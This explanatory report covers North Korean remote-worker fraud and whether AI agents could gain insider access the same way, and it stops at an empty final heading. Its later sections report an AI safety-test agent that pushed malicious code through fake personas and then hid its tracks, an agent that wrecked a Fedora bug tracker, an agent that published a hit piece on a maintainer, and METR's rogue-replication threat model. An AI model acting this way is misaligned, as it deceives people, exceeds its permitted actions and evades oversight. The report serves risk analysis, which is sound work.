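# Fraudulent remote workers and what they show about AI agents gaining insider access

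## How fraudulent remote workers get hired and paid

North Korean IT workers are programmers and other technical staff who work for the North Korean state and take remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities. Companies in the United States and elsewhere have hired them, mostly without knowing it, since at least 2018. The workers build websites, mobile apps and blockchain software, and have worked in healthcare, animation and online gambling. Their government reportedly keeps most of their wages and, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, uses the money to fund weapons of mass destruction and ballistic missiles.

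North Korean programmers apply for jobs under false names because almost no company can lawfully hire them. UN Security Council resolutions forbid member states to give North Koreans work permits. The resolutions also required states to send home, by December 2019, almost all North Koreans earning money in their territory. *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by the eleven governments of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, estimates that 1,000 to 1,500 of the programmers nevertheless work in China, with delegations also in Russia, Laos, Cambodia and four African countries. Others work from inside North Korea.

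Employers risk more than the wages they pay, because a fraudulent worker who gets hired becomes an insider, meaning anyone or anything with legitimate access to an organization's systems. The company itself issues the account, password and laptop, so the worker does not have to break in. AI agents could now become insiders too. These are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and accounts, with little or no human direction at each step. They can write code and answer messages, which is most of what a remote programmer visibly does. Whether an agent could get access the way the North Koreans do, or would get it some other way, depends a good deal on what the human scheme requires, and much of that is not programming.

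### The stages of the scheme

A fraudulent worker applies under a persona, an invented or stolen identity with documents, online profiles and a work history. Some workers forge the documents. Others use the identity of an American who has agreed to lend it or doesn't know it is being used. Workers can also buy or rent parts of a persona. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian in Kyiv, ran a website that sold and rented accounts on American freelance platforms and money-transfer services. Prosecutors alleged that he had managed about 871 proxy identities, according to the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme aimed at denying revenue* (2024). He later pleaded guilty and received 60 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. An employer who looks up an applicant with such a persona finds a US resident with a record of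 past jobs, but the name may belong to a real person other than the one who will write the code.

An application that looks to a recruiter like one person's interest in one job may come from a team with a list of companies it wants to get into. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), a commentary on the monitors' findings, says that workers also go through brokers and the compromised accounts of human-resources staff, and that they favor industries with weak onboarding. Some applications are submitted by other people. In *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, the journalist Greig (2026) quotes an FBI notice from October 2026 on freelancers in South Asia and West Africa whom the North Koreans pay to apply by hand to as many openings as they can in a set period.

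An employer can be wrong to assume that the face on screen at an interview belongs to the applicant, or that the applicant will do the work. The freelancers sometimes sit the interview too, and some Americans take money to appear on camera. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued jointly with other governments in July, describes stand-ins who even meet people in person to win their trust. A code-hosting account that investigators tie to North Korean hackers accidentally exposed résumés for invented people, scripts for introducing oneself and model answers to common interview questions.

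The company ships a laptop to the new hire's stated home in, say, Arizona, and soon sees it connect from an Arizona internet address. The laptop is in Arizona, but the worker is in Dandong or Shenyang, Chinese cities near the North Korean border, or in North Korea itself. The worker reaches the laptop with the help of a facilitator, a person, usually in the target country, who lends the scheme an identity, address, face or bank account. According to Justice Department court papers, facilitators are paid to log in with credentials from the worker or the employer and install remote-access software without permission. A home or office where a facilitator keeps many such machines running is called a laptop farm. The farms also use KVM devices, hardware that relays a computer's keyboard, screen and mouse. Onboarding sometimes includes physical checks, and the FBI has found facilitators submitting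 fingerprints and urine samples on a worker's behalf.

A manager who thinks she is supervising one remote employee may be dealing with several, because the workers operate in teams and the person who answers can change with the time of day. Many are skilled, so the quality of their work may not expose them. Increasingly, though, North Koreans who win these jobs hand the assignments to freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria, pay them a fraction of the salary and keep the rest. The employer is then wrong about who does the work, as well as about the name and location of the person they hired. The North Koreans are also supervised. Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, reports the Treasury's description of a delegation leader in Russia who monitors the workers and makes sure they meet earnings targets.

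The employer believes it is paying an American, and the wages often do go to an American's account. The account holder keeps a cut and sends the rest abroad. Workers may also avoid direct deposit by asking to be paid in cryptocurrency or through a money-transfer service. Brokers then convert the earnings. According to the Treasury Department, the head of a Vietnamese company converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans between mid-2023 and mid-2025. 38 North fairly criticizes the monitors for documenting many such episodes without showing how they connect, which leaves it unclear where interrupting the chain would do the most damage.

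Some fraudulent workers extort the companies that hire them, and in a few cases they steal money outright. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, says the scheme has two purposes: earning wages and collecting sensitive data to extort the company later. An employer that discovers the fraud and closes the worker's account may therefore be too late to protect its files. Workers who lost their positions have threatened to publish corporate data unless they received large sums, and the FBI reports that some hired Americans to go to victim companies and intimidate people. The monitors think that IT workers were probably behind the 2024 theft of $62.5 million in cryptocurrency from Munchables, an online game. The thieves then struggled to move the stolen funds, so 38 North infers that they were trained as developers and had little experience with laundering.

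### The Christina Chapman case

Christina Chapman of Litchfield Park, Arizona, ran the best-documented laptop farm. From October 2020 to October 2023, she conspired with overseas workers to steal Americans' identities and use them to apply for remote jobs, according to the Justice Department's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme That Illegally Generated $17 Million*. Many of the jobs came through temporary staffing firms and other contractors, so the company whose systems a worker accessed had often not hired that worker itself.

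The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), which carries the Justice Department's sentencing announcement, puts the final count at 68 stolen identities and 309 deceived businesses in the United States, plus two abroad. The employers included a top-five television network, a Silicon Valley technology company, an aerospace manufacturer, a carmaker and a luxury retailer. The workers had chosen some of these companies in advance and kept a file of their job postings. They also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies, but were generally unsuccessful.

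Chapman received the laptops, kept them running in her house, and attached a note to each giving the company and identity that went with it. She sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad, including several shipments to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. She also received wages by direct deposit into her own accounts, forged payroll checks in the names of the stolen identities, and forwarded money overseas. The conspirators caused false information to reach the Department of Homeland Security more than 100 times. Tax authorities received wage reports in the names of the real Americans, more than 70 of whom ended up with false tax liabilities for jobs they had never held.

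The workers earned more than $17.1 million from 309 employers, an average of about $55,000 per employer. The announcements don't give durations, but this average suggests that many of the jobs lasted months rather than years. Fortune (2025) reported that the $176,850 judgment against Chapman equals what she charged the North Koreans for her help, which is about one percent of the wages. In return, she did physical tasks for the scheme and provided an American address, an internet connection and a bank account.

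Agents searched the house in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops. Police arrested Chapman in May 2024, and in February 2025 she pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. On July 24, 2025, Judge Randolph Moss sentenced her to 102 months in prison and three years of supervised release. He also ordered her to forfeit $284,555.92 that was due to go to the North Koreans. Chapman claimed not to have known that a sanctioned country was involved, according to an earlier article in Fortune (2025). Didenko, by contrast, acknowledged in messages that he believed he was helping North Koreans. One of his customers asked him to send a laptop from one of his farms to Chapman's, so the two operations, which prosecutors charged separately, served at least some of the same people.

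### From the first advisory to the 2026 raids

In May 2022, the State and Treasury Departments and the FBI issued the US government's first detailed public advisory on the scheme. According to a Justice Department indictment (2024), the advisory warned that North Korea had sent out thousands of skilled IT workers who posed as foreign or US-based teleworkers. By then the pandemic had made it common for companies to hire remote workers whom nobody in the office had met. Chapman's conspiracy began in the pandemic's first year.

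Later warnings reflected changes in the scheme. In October 2023 the United States and South Korea published more warning signs, and in May 2024 the FBI focused on Americans who host laptops. The notice of January 23, 2025 described a more aggressive tactic, stealing company data and using it for extortion, as the Justice Department (2025) noted when it announced another set of indictments that day. Until then the advisories had mainly treated the workers as a sanctions problem, because a company that hired one got its code written but unknowingly paid a weapons program. Extortion also made the workers a direct danger to their employers. In July 2025 the FBI (2025) added that some Americans who help the workers do so unwittingly.

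Prosecutions also increased. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced actions across 16 states in which investigators seized about 200 computers, 29 financial accounts and 21 fraudulent websites. Kejia Wang of New Jersey pleaded guilty that September and was later sentenced to 108 months in prison, slightly more than Chapman. The Justice Department said the scheme he and Zhenxing Wang worked for had used at least 80 stolen identities to place workers at more than 100 companies.

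The alert of July 31, 2026 involved more governments than earlier alerts. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, says the State Department and the FBI issued it with ten allied nations. diplo.news' *Foreign ministries issue warnings regarding North Korean IT specialists* (2026) gives the total as eleven nations and names Germany, the United States, Japan, France, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The alert spends four pages on how the workers operate, followed by a checklist for freelance platforms and another for anyone who hires.

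The alert contains only modest claims about AI. The governments state that the workers use increasingly sophisticated methods, "including the integration of AI", to hide who they are and expand their activities. Their hiring checklist includes discrepancies in video meetings as warning signs, among them photo-ID mismatches and "video feeds that appear to be manipulated or artificially generated". The governments say only that several signs together may indicate fraud. They don't report that the workers routinely use deepfakes (synthetic or altered video, images or audio that show a person as someone else) in interviews. Such advice can quickly lose its value. The governments list clumsy machine translation as a clue, then add that language models may now produce convincing profiles. They also urge platforms to require in-person interviews, but describe proxies who establish in-person contact.

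Between September 21 and 25, 2026, the FBI searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and KVM devices, about 100 of them in North Texas. In the Justice Department's *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026), the head of the FBI's Dallas office said each laptop potentially represents one company that hired a North Korean worker. The US Attorney's Office announced no arrests over the seizures, according to Texas Public Radio's *FBI raids North Texas homes* (2026).

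When the raids became public in October, the Justice Department also announced an indictment of two Americans, Michael James Bostelle of Pennsylvania and Juan Cecilio Pena Carrillo of Texas, along with several Chinese and North Korean nationals. Prosecutors accuse the two men of hosting laptops from 2019 to 2026 and of helping workers earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies. Greig asked the department whether the indictment and the raids were linked and got no answer, so the $3 million shouldn't be taken as what the Texas farms earned. It is also unclear how much the raids achieved. *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*, published by iTnews, reports that researchers expected the disruption to be short-lived.

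Two weeks later, on October 28, the Treasury sanctioned two Russians whom it accuses of each laundering about $3.5 million for a North Korean company that manages IT workers. It also sanctioned several North Korean managers and six of the workers.

### How much the scheme earns

Most accounts put the workers' earnings at nearly $800 million for 2024, a figure from the Treasury Department's March 2026 sanctions announcement, which gives no method. Other accounts present an estimate for one year as an annual rate, and in July 2025 Fortune was still giving "up to $600 million annually". The eleven monitoring states, by contrast, explain how they count cryptocurrency theft. They include only heists that they can attribute to North Korea with a high degree of certainty, so their total of $1.19 billion for 2024 is a minimum.

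The $800 million figure fits badly with the other published numbers. According to 38 North's summary, the monitors estimate that a worker typically earns $3,500 to $10,000 a month. At those rates, earning $800 million a year would take about 6,700 to 19,000 workers. In their own report, the monitors place the overwhelming majority of the workers in China and estimate that there are 1,000 to 1,500 there. Even if 1,500 workers each earned $10,000 a month, they would bring in only $180 million a year.

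Several things could explain the gap. The count may leave out people who work from inside North Korea, where the monitors also found IT facilities, and the best earners make far more than the typical range. The total may include income other than wages. The typical wage may also be too low. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Wages of North Korean overseas IT workers seized to fund Govt* (2024) reports that an earlier UN panel put earnings at $15,000 to $60,000 a month. At that rate, 1,500 workers would earn between $270 million and $1.08 billion a year. The October 2026 sanctions provide limited evidence for the lower wage range. The six workers whom the Treasury named had together earned at least $750,000 since 2025, or roughly $5,700 a month each if all of them worked throughout. But that figure is a minimum, and six people are too few to support a national estimate.

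Court cases give firmer figures but cover only part of the scheme. Wages in the Chapman, Wang and Bostelle cases total about $25 million over several years, or about three percent of the $800 million the Treasury attributes to 2024 alone. Either prosecutors have reached only a small part of the scheme or the Treasury's estimate is too high, and the public evidence doesn't settle which. Figures can change a lot even in a single well-investigated case. Prosecutors first said Chapman's scheme involved at least $6.8 million and more than 60 identities, but nine months later the figure for wages was $17.1 million. Nobody has published an estimate of the number of laptop farms, as The Record noted when Chapman went to prison. Hundreds of companies have certainly hired these workers, but the $800 million figure is best treated as an official estimate that outsiders cannot check.

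### Four ways an AI could hold an insider role

AI "getting hired" can refer to situations that differ in who the organization thinks is using the account, who is actually using it, and whether a human is in charge. A check that works in one situation may be useless in another.

| Situation | What the organization believes | What is true | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a fraudster's instrument | A named person does the job | Another person does it, with AI's help | The fraudster |
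| Agent hired under a false human identity | A named person does the job | An agent does it, and the employee does not exist as described | Nobody |
| Declared agent | An AI agent does the job | An AI agent does the job | The organization |
| Undeclared agent in a genuine employee's job | The employee does the job | The employee is real, but an agent does the work | The employee, perhaps loosely |

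Fraudulent remote workers already use AI as a tool. The Treasury says, for instance, that one of the North Korean companies it sanctioned in October 2026 has helped workers use AI to try to get hired. The scheme still has the same stages and still relies on the facilitator and the laptop farm, but AI makes some of the labor cheaper.

An AI agent hired under a false human identity, with nobody directing it, would differ from AI used as a tool by a human fraudster. It would have to pass through the same stages, including steps that require a body, such as receiving a parcel or giving a fingerprint, which the North Koreans still pay other people to do. None of the prosecutions or alerts described above involves such an agent. The difference between the two cases is a matter of degree, since a fraudster could hand over first the applications, then the interviews, then the daily work. It is reasonable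 to draw the line according to who makes the decisions. If a person chose the target, collects the pay and steps in when something goes wrong, that person is still running the fraud, with AI as a very capable tool.

A declared agent is one that the organization knows is an AI and has given access. It doesn't need a false identity or a job interview to get that access. It is fully an insider because it can read the files and use the systems that an employee in the same role would.

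The remaining case is an employee who passes every identity check honestly and then lets an agent do her job through her account. An agent is undeclared whenever the organization believes that a human is using the agent's account, so the term also covers an agent with a false identity. But the two cases call for different defenses. Identity proofing, which establishes that a claimed identity exists and belongs to the person presenting it, might expose an invented employee. It would not flag this one, because nothing was wrong when she was hired. The closest human precedent is the North Korean worker who subcontracts his assignments to a freelancer in Lahore or Lagos. There, too, the account is in good standing, but the employer is wrong about who is using it.

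## The case that AI agents will follow the same route

A company that hires a remote programmer may never meet her. Her manager knows her from messages, video calls and the code she hands in, and the North Korean IT workers have shown that a stranger can supply all of these under someone else's name. The case for expecting AI agents to do the same can be put as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

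1. Remote employers judge applicants and employees only by their text, their video and their finished work.
2. AI can now produce text, video and work that satisfy a remote employer.
3. Where a step requires a body, a home address or a bank account, an impostor can pay a person to supply it.
4. So an employer can hire an AI agent under a false human identity, as employers have already hired human impostors.

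The first premise is nearly true. Some employers insist on a physical check or a meeting, but a defender of the argument can count these among the tasks an impostor pays someone else to do. Employers who rely on written applications are already struggling. Losowsky (2026), who was hiring an engineer for the news organizations The Markup and CalMatters, found it "incredibly hard to know who is even real". The applicants he doubted may all have been people using AI, but his experience suggests that a well-written application now proves little.

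Evidence for the second premise is uneven. It is fairly good for written messages and some kinds of programming, and much of it comes from the North Korean workers themselves. It doesn't settle whether software can also use a deepfake to get through a live interview, or keep up a whole job for months. Other evidence on those questions comes later, as does the test of the third premise. North Korean teams plainly can hire helpers, but an agent working alone would have to find, persuade and pay them itself.

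Even if all three premises hold, they show only that an agent could get hired. For an agent to actually seek a job, someone must direct it to, or it must be pursuing a goal that a salary or an employee's account would serve. Fraudsters who automate one stage after another might eventually leave the whole scheme to an agent. Since at least 2023, AI safety researchers have also worried about agents that earn money to keep themselves running.

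### How much of the work AI already does

In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described how North Korean operatives had been using Claude to get and keep remote jobs. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), its investigators found many accounts by following up public reporting on the scheme, and more through private exchanges of threat intelligence. The sample is therefore skewed towards workers whom somebody had already noticed, and who may be clumsier than the rest.

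The operatives mostly asked for programming. Frontend development, building the parts of a website or app that users see, made up 61 percent of the activity. General programming and scripting, including writing short Python programs, made up 26 percent, interview preparation 10 percent, and backend development, the work on servers and databases, 3 percent. If these proportions are typical, the findings provide a good deal of evidence about AI doing web-interface work under a false name, but much less about AI doing other technical jobs.

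Anthropic also classes about 80 percent of the use as consistent with active employment. It doesn't explain how this figure fits with the breakdown, in which the programming categories add up to 90 percent. Some of the programming was presumably for the coding tests and sample portfolios that applicants need to get hired. The breakdown also has no category for emails and chat, although the operatives relied on Claude for those too. The percentages are best read as rough proportions, but they suggest that the operatives used Claude mainly to keep jobs they already had.

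The operatives did not appear able to write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without Claude. They needed step-by-step guidance to build basic parts of a web page, and they had Claude draft their emails and explain what colleagues meant. The report illustrates this with simulated prompts in which a user asks how to use Outlook or what a colleague means by a remark about the first picnic of the season. Before they were hired, the operatives had used Claude to invent career histories, tailor résumés to job descriptions and get real-time help during coding assessments.

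Some of the report's conclusions go further than this evidence. A competent programmer may ask a model for a routine component to save time, so a request in a chat log doesn't prove that the person couldn't write it. Very basic questions are better evidence of inability, but they come from the accounts that Anthropic happened to find. The report nevertheless concludes that AI has effectively removed the limit that North Korea's training capacity once placed on the number of workers it could send out. That may be true, but other investigators describe many of the workers as skilled, and a set of banned accounts can't show how many of the other workers could do the work without AI.

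It is also unclear how prestigious the jobs were. Anthropic's full report says the operatives held jobs at Fortune 500 companies "according to public reporting". The shorter summary on Anthropic's website omits that qualification and presents employment at Fortune 500 technology companies as the company's own finding. The full report's more cautious wording is safer to rely on, because Anthropic could see what the operatives typed into Claude, but its report cites no employer. Its statement that their work met employers' expectations also calls for caution, since it seems to be inferred from the fact that they kept working.

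Still, if the findings are even roughly right, some employers were already paying largely for a model's work. A company that thought it had hired a frontend developer got code and emails written by Claude and passed along by someone who could have written neither. The model replaced the freelancers whom other North Korean workers pay, and it cost much less. This is the best support for the claim that AI can do work that a remote employer will accept, because real managers judged the work and were paying for it. The evidence dates from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

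People chose the jobs, set up the personas, applied, sat the interviews and collected the pay, so these cases do not show that the companies had hired an AI. People also decided what to ask the model and which answers to send on, and they noticed when a manager was waiting for a reply. This work may not take much technical skill, but the job would soon have ended without it. An AI agent would have to do all of it unprompted.

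Because the operatives relied on Claude, Anthropic could also disrupt their work, even though it had no part in hiring them. It banned the accounts it found and improved its tools for matching activity on its service against known signs of the scheme. An agent that ran on a commercial model could likewise suddenly lose its ability to work, whatever its employer believed. It could avoid this risk only by running on a copy of a model that no company could switch off.

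### Freelance work as income for a self-sustaining agent

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues had described such an agent two years earlier, in the 2023 paper *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They worked in the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The paper defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability of an AI system to keep itself going and spread without human help. A system has this ability to the extent that it can do four things by itself. It can make money, "for example through freelance work or cybercrime". It can use money or other resources to get more computing power. It can install its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on new machines and improve itself. It can also recognize when a strategy is failing and try another.

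The definition doesn't require the system to escape from its developer, because someone might steal or leak the weights first. The worry was that copies running outside human control could spend what they earned on more copies, and that nobody could easily predict what thousands or millions of them might do over several years.

Agents in 2023 were far from able to do this. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on an early Claude model, and gave each the same 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a set of files to carrying out a phishing attack on a consenting student. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often proposed sensible plans but then got stuck, and frequently failed even to open an account with an email provider. In the phishing test, one agent researched a different person with the same name as its target. None of the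 12 tasks involved earning money.

This early work describes agents earning income, with freelance work as an example in the definition, but it does not explain how an agent would pass an identity check, whose name it would use or where the payments would go. North Korean teams spend much of their effort on these problems, and people like Didenko made a business of solving them. The paper also raises the possibility of agents paying people to commit crimes, which is close to the argument's third premise, but only as something large populations of agents might do, and it does not test this.

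METR developed the idea in a 2024 essay, "The Rogue Replication Threat Model". In later evaluations, it uses "rogue replication" for AI systems that can acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and can evade attempts to shut them down. In one of these evaluations, of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged rogue replication very unlikely over the following six months. It estimated that the model succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 40 minutes. On a deliberately aggressive projection, OpenAI's models would have the same success rate on tasks of about 13 and a half hours by April 2026, which METR judged would still not be enough for rogue replication.

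METR's reasons matter more here than its forecast, which covered a period that has now ended. Agents did worse in messy real-world settings than on benchmarks. They could solve hour-long programming problems but could still make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. METR also expected that a rogue agent would need to be far more reliable than agents then were to hide from law enforcement and fraud prevention teams. An agent posing as an employee would face similar opposition from banks, payroll departments and anyone at the company who became suspicious.

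But replicating is much harder than holding a job. An agent fails to replicate if it loses its income, its servers or its cover, but an impostor who lasts three months in a job has still been paid and has read the company's files. Many of the jobs in the Chapman case were probably short too. METR's finding is therefore evidence against a self-sustaining population of AI freelancers in the period it covered, but it is weaker evidence on whether one agent could get through one careless hiring process.

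By early 2026 METR was more worried, but about agents that AI companies were already using internally. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how they used and monitored them. METR asked whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures. It expected the plausible robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies had given these agents their access, so the report offers no support for the idea that agents would get in through a job application.

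### Agents that people took for human contributors

No AI agent is publicly known to have passed as human and won a paid job or contract without a person directing it. The closest documented cases come from open-source software, where strangers propose changes to a project's code and volunteer maintainers decide whether to accept them. Contributors often know each other only by a username and a record of past work, so the argument's first premise fits open source even better than remote employment.

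An agent with the persona "Kai Gritun" came closest to looking for a job. Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that the account proposed more than 100 changes in two weeks, and that maintainers accepted some of them into widely used projects, including Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn. It did not disclose that it was an AI, so it built its reputation on people assuming it was human, or at least not asking. The agent then emailed maintainers to ask for paid work, citing the accepted changes as proof of competence, and in those emails it said that it was an AI.

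People can also mistake an agent's work for the work of a real person they could look up. In *My AI Contributed to Open Source Without Telling Me*, kody-w (2026) describes how a stranger complimented him on a feature he hadn't written. His agent had submitted 338 lines of code under his name to Gastown, a project by the programmer Steve Yegge, and the project accepted them in January 2026. A background check on the contributor would have found a real person with a real history. But Gastown is a tool for managing AI agents, so its maintainers may not have minded who or what wrote the code.

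Neither agent became an insider, because an accepted change gives its author no password and no authority over the next change. In May 2026, an agent did act with a trusted contributor's access at Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, but it used the existing account of a contributor named Nathan Giovannini rather than earning access itself. *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* (Rudra, 2026) reports that someone had hijacked the account, while Linuxiac's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* calls the compromise alleged.

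The agent reassigned and closed bug reports, posted made-up fixes and persuaded maintainers to accept questionable code into Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. Other projects also accepted some of its changes, according to *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*. Adam Williamson, who works on Fedora's quality assurance, eventually wrote to Giovannini that the account seemed to be using "some kind of agentic AI system" with erratic results. Fedora revoked the account's group privileges, and developers reversed the changes to the installer. The agent got that far because other contributors trusted a familiar account, and it was discovered because its work was bad, so a more competent agent might have lasted longer.

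*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted changes to open-source code, found that 86.9 percent of the projects it examined had no guidelines on AI agents. More than two thirds of the AI-assisted changes came from people who had not previously owned any of the code. Reviewers approved changes from contributors with less ownership faster than those from core members, and with lighter review. This may partly be because newcomers propose smaller changes, and the study covered people working with AI, not agents posing as people. Still, the findings give little reason to think that reviewers scrutinize unfamiliar contributors more closely.

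A project that does have a rule can reject an agent's work at once if people recognize it as an agent. Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, requires a human who can show that they understand any new code. When an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change in February 2026, a maintainer routinely closed the request, as he recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent responded by publishing an article that attacked his character. A later post on the blog reports that the agent's operator came forward, so a person was behind this agent too, though the supervision may have been loose.

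The case that best fits the fear of an agent inventing people for its own purposes happened in a July 2026 safety test, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network the institute had built. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the instructions mistakenly told the model that the intended route was off limits, which made the task nearly impossible within the rules. After its permitted attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project that it believed the network relied on. It then created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code.

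At least one person thought the accounts belonged to humans. Sinan Can Demir, a recent computer science graduate contributing to the project to strengthen his résumé, noticed the malicious code and warned the maintainers. 凤凰网's *AI开小号骗人，被大学生抓包了* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes the long argument that followed. The account that had submitted the code insisted it was harmless, and "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer from Germany, said she had checked it too. Demir learned he had been arguing with an AI only when AISI told him. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

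The personas were convincing enough, but the deception failed because Demir read the code and the maintainer rejected it. AISI discovered what was happening separately, when its security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic on July 28. Nobody had asked the model to impersonate anyone. It used false identities because the direct way to its goal was blocked. An agent that needed an employee's access might apply for a job for the same reason.

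The test was also far from normal use. AISI had given the model internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, leaves it uncertain whether the model understood that it was dealing with real people, while Constantin reports that the model continued even after being told that its targets were real. The paper counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" and found that newer models began the same attack far less often when it replayed the situation.

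## The case that people will go on running the schemes

The agents that passed for human in open-source projects had no employer. Investigators have so far found people in charge of the fraud that reaches company payrolls, and there are good reasons to expect that to continue. On this view, AI makes résumés, interview answers and code less work to produce, and fraudsters use the time saved to apply to more companies and hold more jobs. Employers would then face more and better human-run fraud, and few if any applicants that no person controls.

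People could go on running the schemes even if AI becomes much more capable, because a fraudster can give nearly every task to software and still pick the target, control the bank account and decide when to threaten the employer. North Korea has good reason to keep that control, since it runs its scheme for money and already sets its workers earnings targets.

### What Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have seen

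In March 2026 Microsoft reported that most malicious use of AI still consisted of producing text, code or media, while people kept control of aims, targets and the decision to act. Much of Microsoft's evidence comes from North Korean remote workers it tracks as Jasper Sleet. They used AI to suggest names that suited a nationality and to extract the required skills from job advertisements. They used the Faceswap app to put their own faces into stolen identity documents, and sometimes reused one AI-generated photo, slightly altered, for several personas. In interviews they did the talking themselves, using voice-changing software to disguise their accents.

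Microsoft had also seen attackers experiment with agents, but not on a large scale, which it attributed mainly to unreliability and operational risk. A partial exception in its report is Coral Sleet, a second North Korean group, which had used agentic tools for a whole chain of tasks, from creating fake company websites to setting up servers and testing malicious code. But that group was trying to lure people into running malware, which didn't require holding down a job. Microsoft's analysts also look for groups of people, so they might mistake an agent working for nobody for another human operator.

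OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) describes what suspected fraudsters typed into its models from dozens of accounts, which it banned. They used the models at every stage of recruitment, including to generate résumés, invent referees and answer interview questions. Once apparently hired, they asked for code, messages to coworkers, and cover stories for avoiding video calls or logging in from the wrong country. They also drafted social media posts to recruit real people who would host laptops or lend their identities. OpenAI did not see them use its speech-to-speech tools.

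By June the users had begun to automate. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) distinguishes a core group of operators from apparent contractors. The core group ran scripts that turned job descriptions and persona profiles into résumés with consistent work histories, and wrote what looked like advertisements for contractors. The apparent contractors, some of them possibly in Africa, used ChatGPT to complete applications and to ask the core group about their pay. OpenAI could not establish where any of these people were or whether they had succeeded. It connected them with North Korea only because they behaved like its known IT workers.

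Automating the résumés does not seem to have reduced the need for people. Someone still had to submit the applications and answer recruiters' calls, and faster résumé writing allowed more of both. The FBI's October 2026 notice about freelancers who apply for jobs by hand suggests that the schemes still rely on people after more than a year of rapid progress in AI, even though filling in forms is among the easiest parts to automate. Job sites' defenses against bots may make hand-typed applications worth paying for.

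Microsoft's remark about agents has held up less well. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) reported that attackers were increasingly deploying autonomous frameworks in which several agents work together. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, November 2026) described Google's findings on a suspected North Korean group that had broken into cryptocurrency organizations in North America and Europe. The group combined AI-enabled social engineering with abuse of its victims' AI coding assistants.

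Unreliability is therefore no longer a strong reason to expect criminals to avoid agents. But the move to agents in hacking may not carry over to employment fraud, because a hacker who breaks into a network doesn't need to have a home address, pass a drug test or open a bank account for a salary. Even a highly autonomous attack can begin with a person choosing the victim.

### How Nisos got inside a North Korean cell

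The fullest public account of who does what in one of these schemes comes from Nisos, an American company that investigates risks from employees and job applicants. In June 2025 a man applied for a remote job as its lead AI architect. According to Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026), his résumé repeated language from the job advertisement, and other résumés under the same name listed different employers and universities. The interviewers asked how Hurricane George, which they had made up, had affected his part of Florida. He looked at another screen, said "How can I say?" and then described the storm.

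Working with law enforcement, Nisos then hired him on a fake contract and sent a laptop carrying monitoring software to a Florida address he had given. Rubrik's *The Cell* (2026), a summary of a podcast episode on the investigation, says the laptop's camera showed a walk-in closet with a row of open machines. Their screens displayed the logos of a healthcare company, an insurance brokerage and a mortgage company. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* adds that Nisos found roughly 40 devices on the network, about 20 of them active.

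The man, who called himself Joseph, exposed the rest of the cell by logging into his personal Google account on the laptop. The passwords saved in that account included one for the chat service Discord. The cell used its Discord server to record applications, interviews, rejections and offers. A leaderboard ranked the operatives by output, and a channel named "horror" collected failed attempts so that others could learn from them.

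These records are better evidence than a company's guess about who was behind an application, but they have weaknesses. People ranked on a leaderboard have a reason to inflate their numbers. The cell may also be unrepresentative, since Nisos found it through a careless member. And Nisos sells services for detecting fraudulent applicants and insider threats, so it benefits when employers are alarmed.

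### Who did the work

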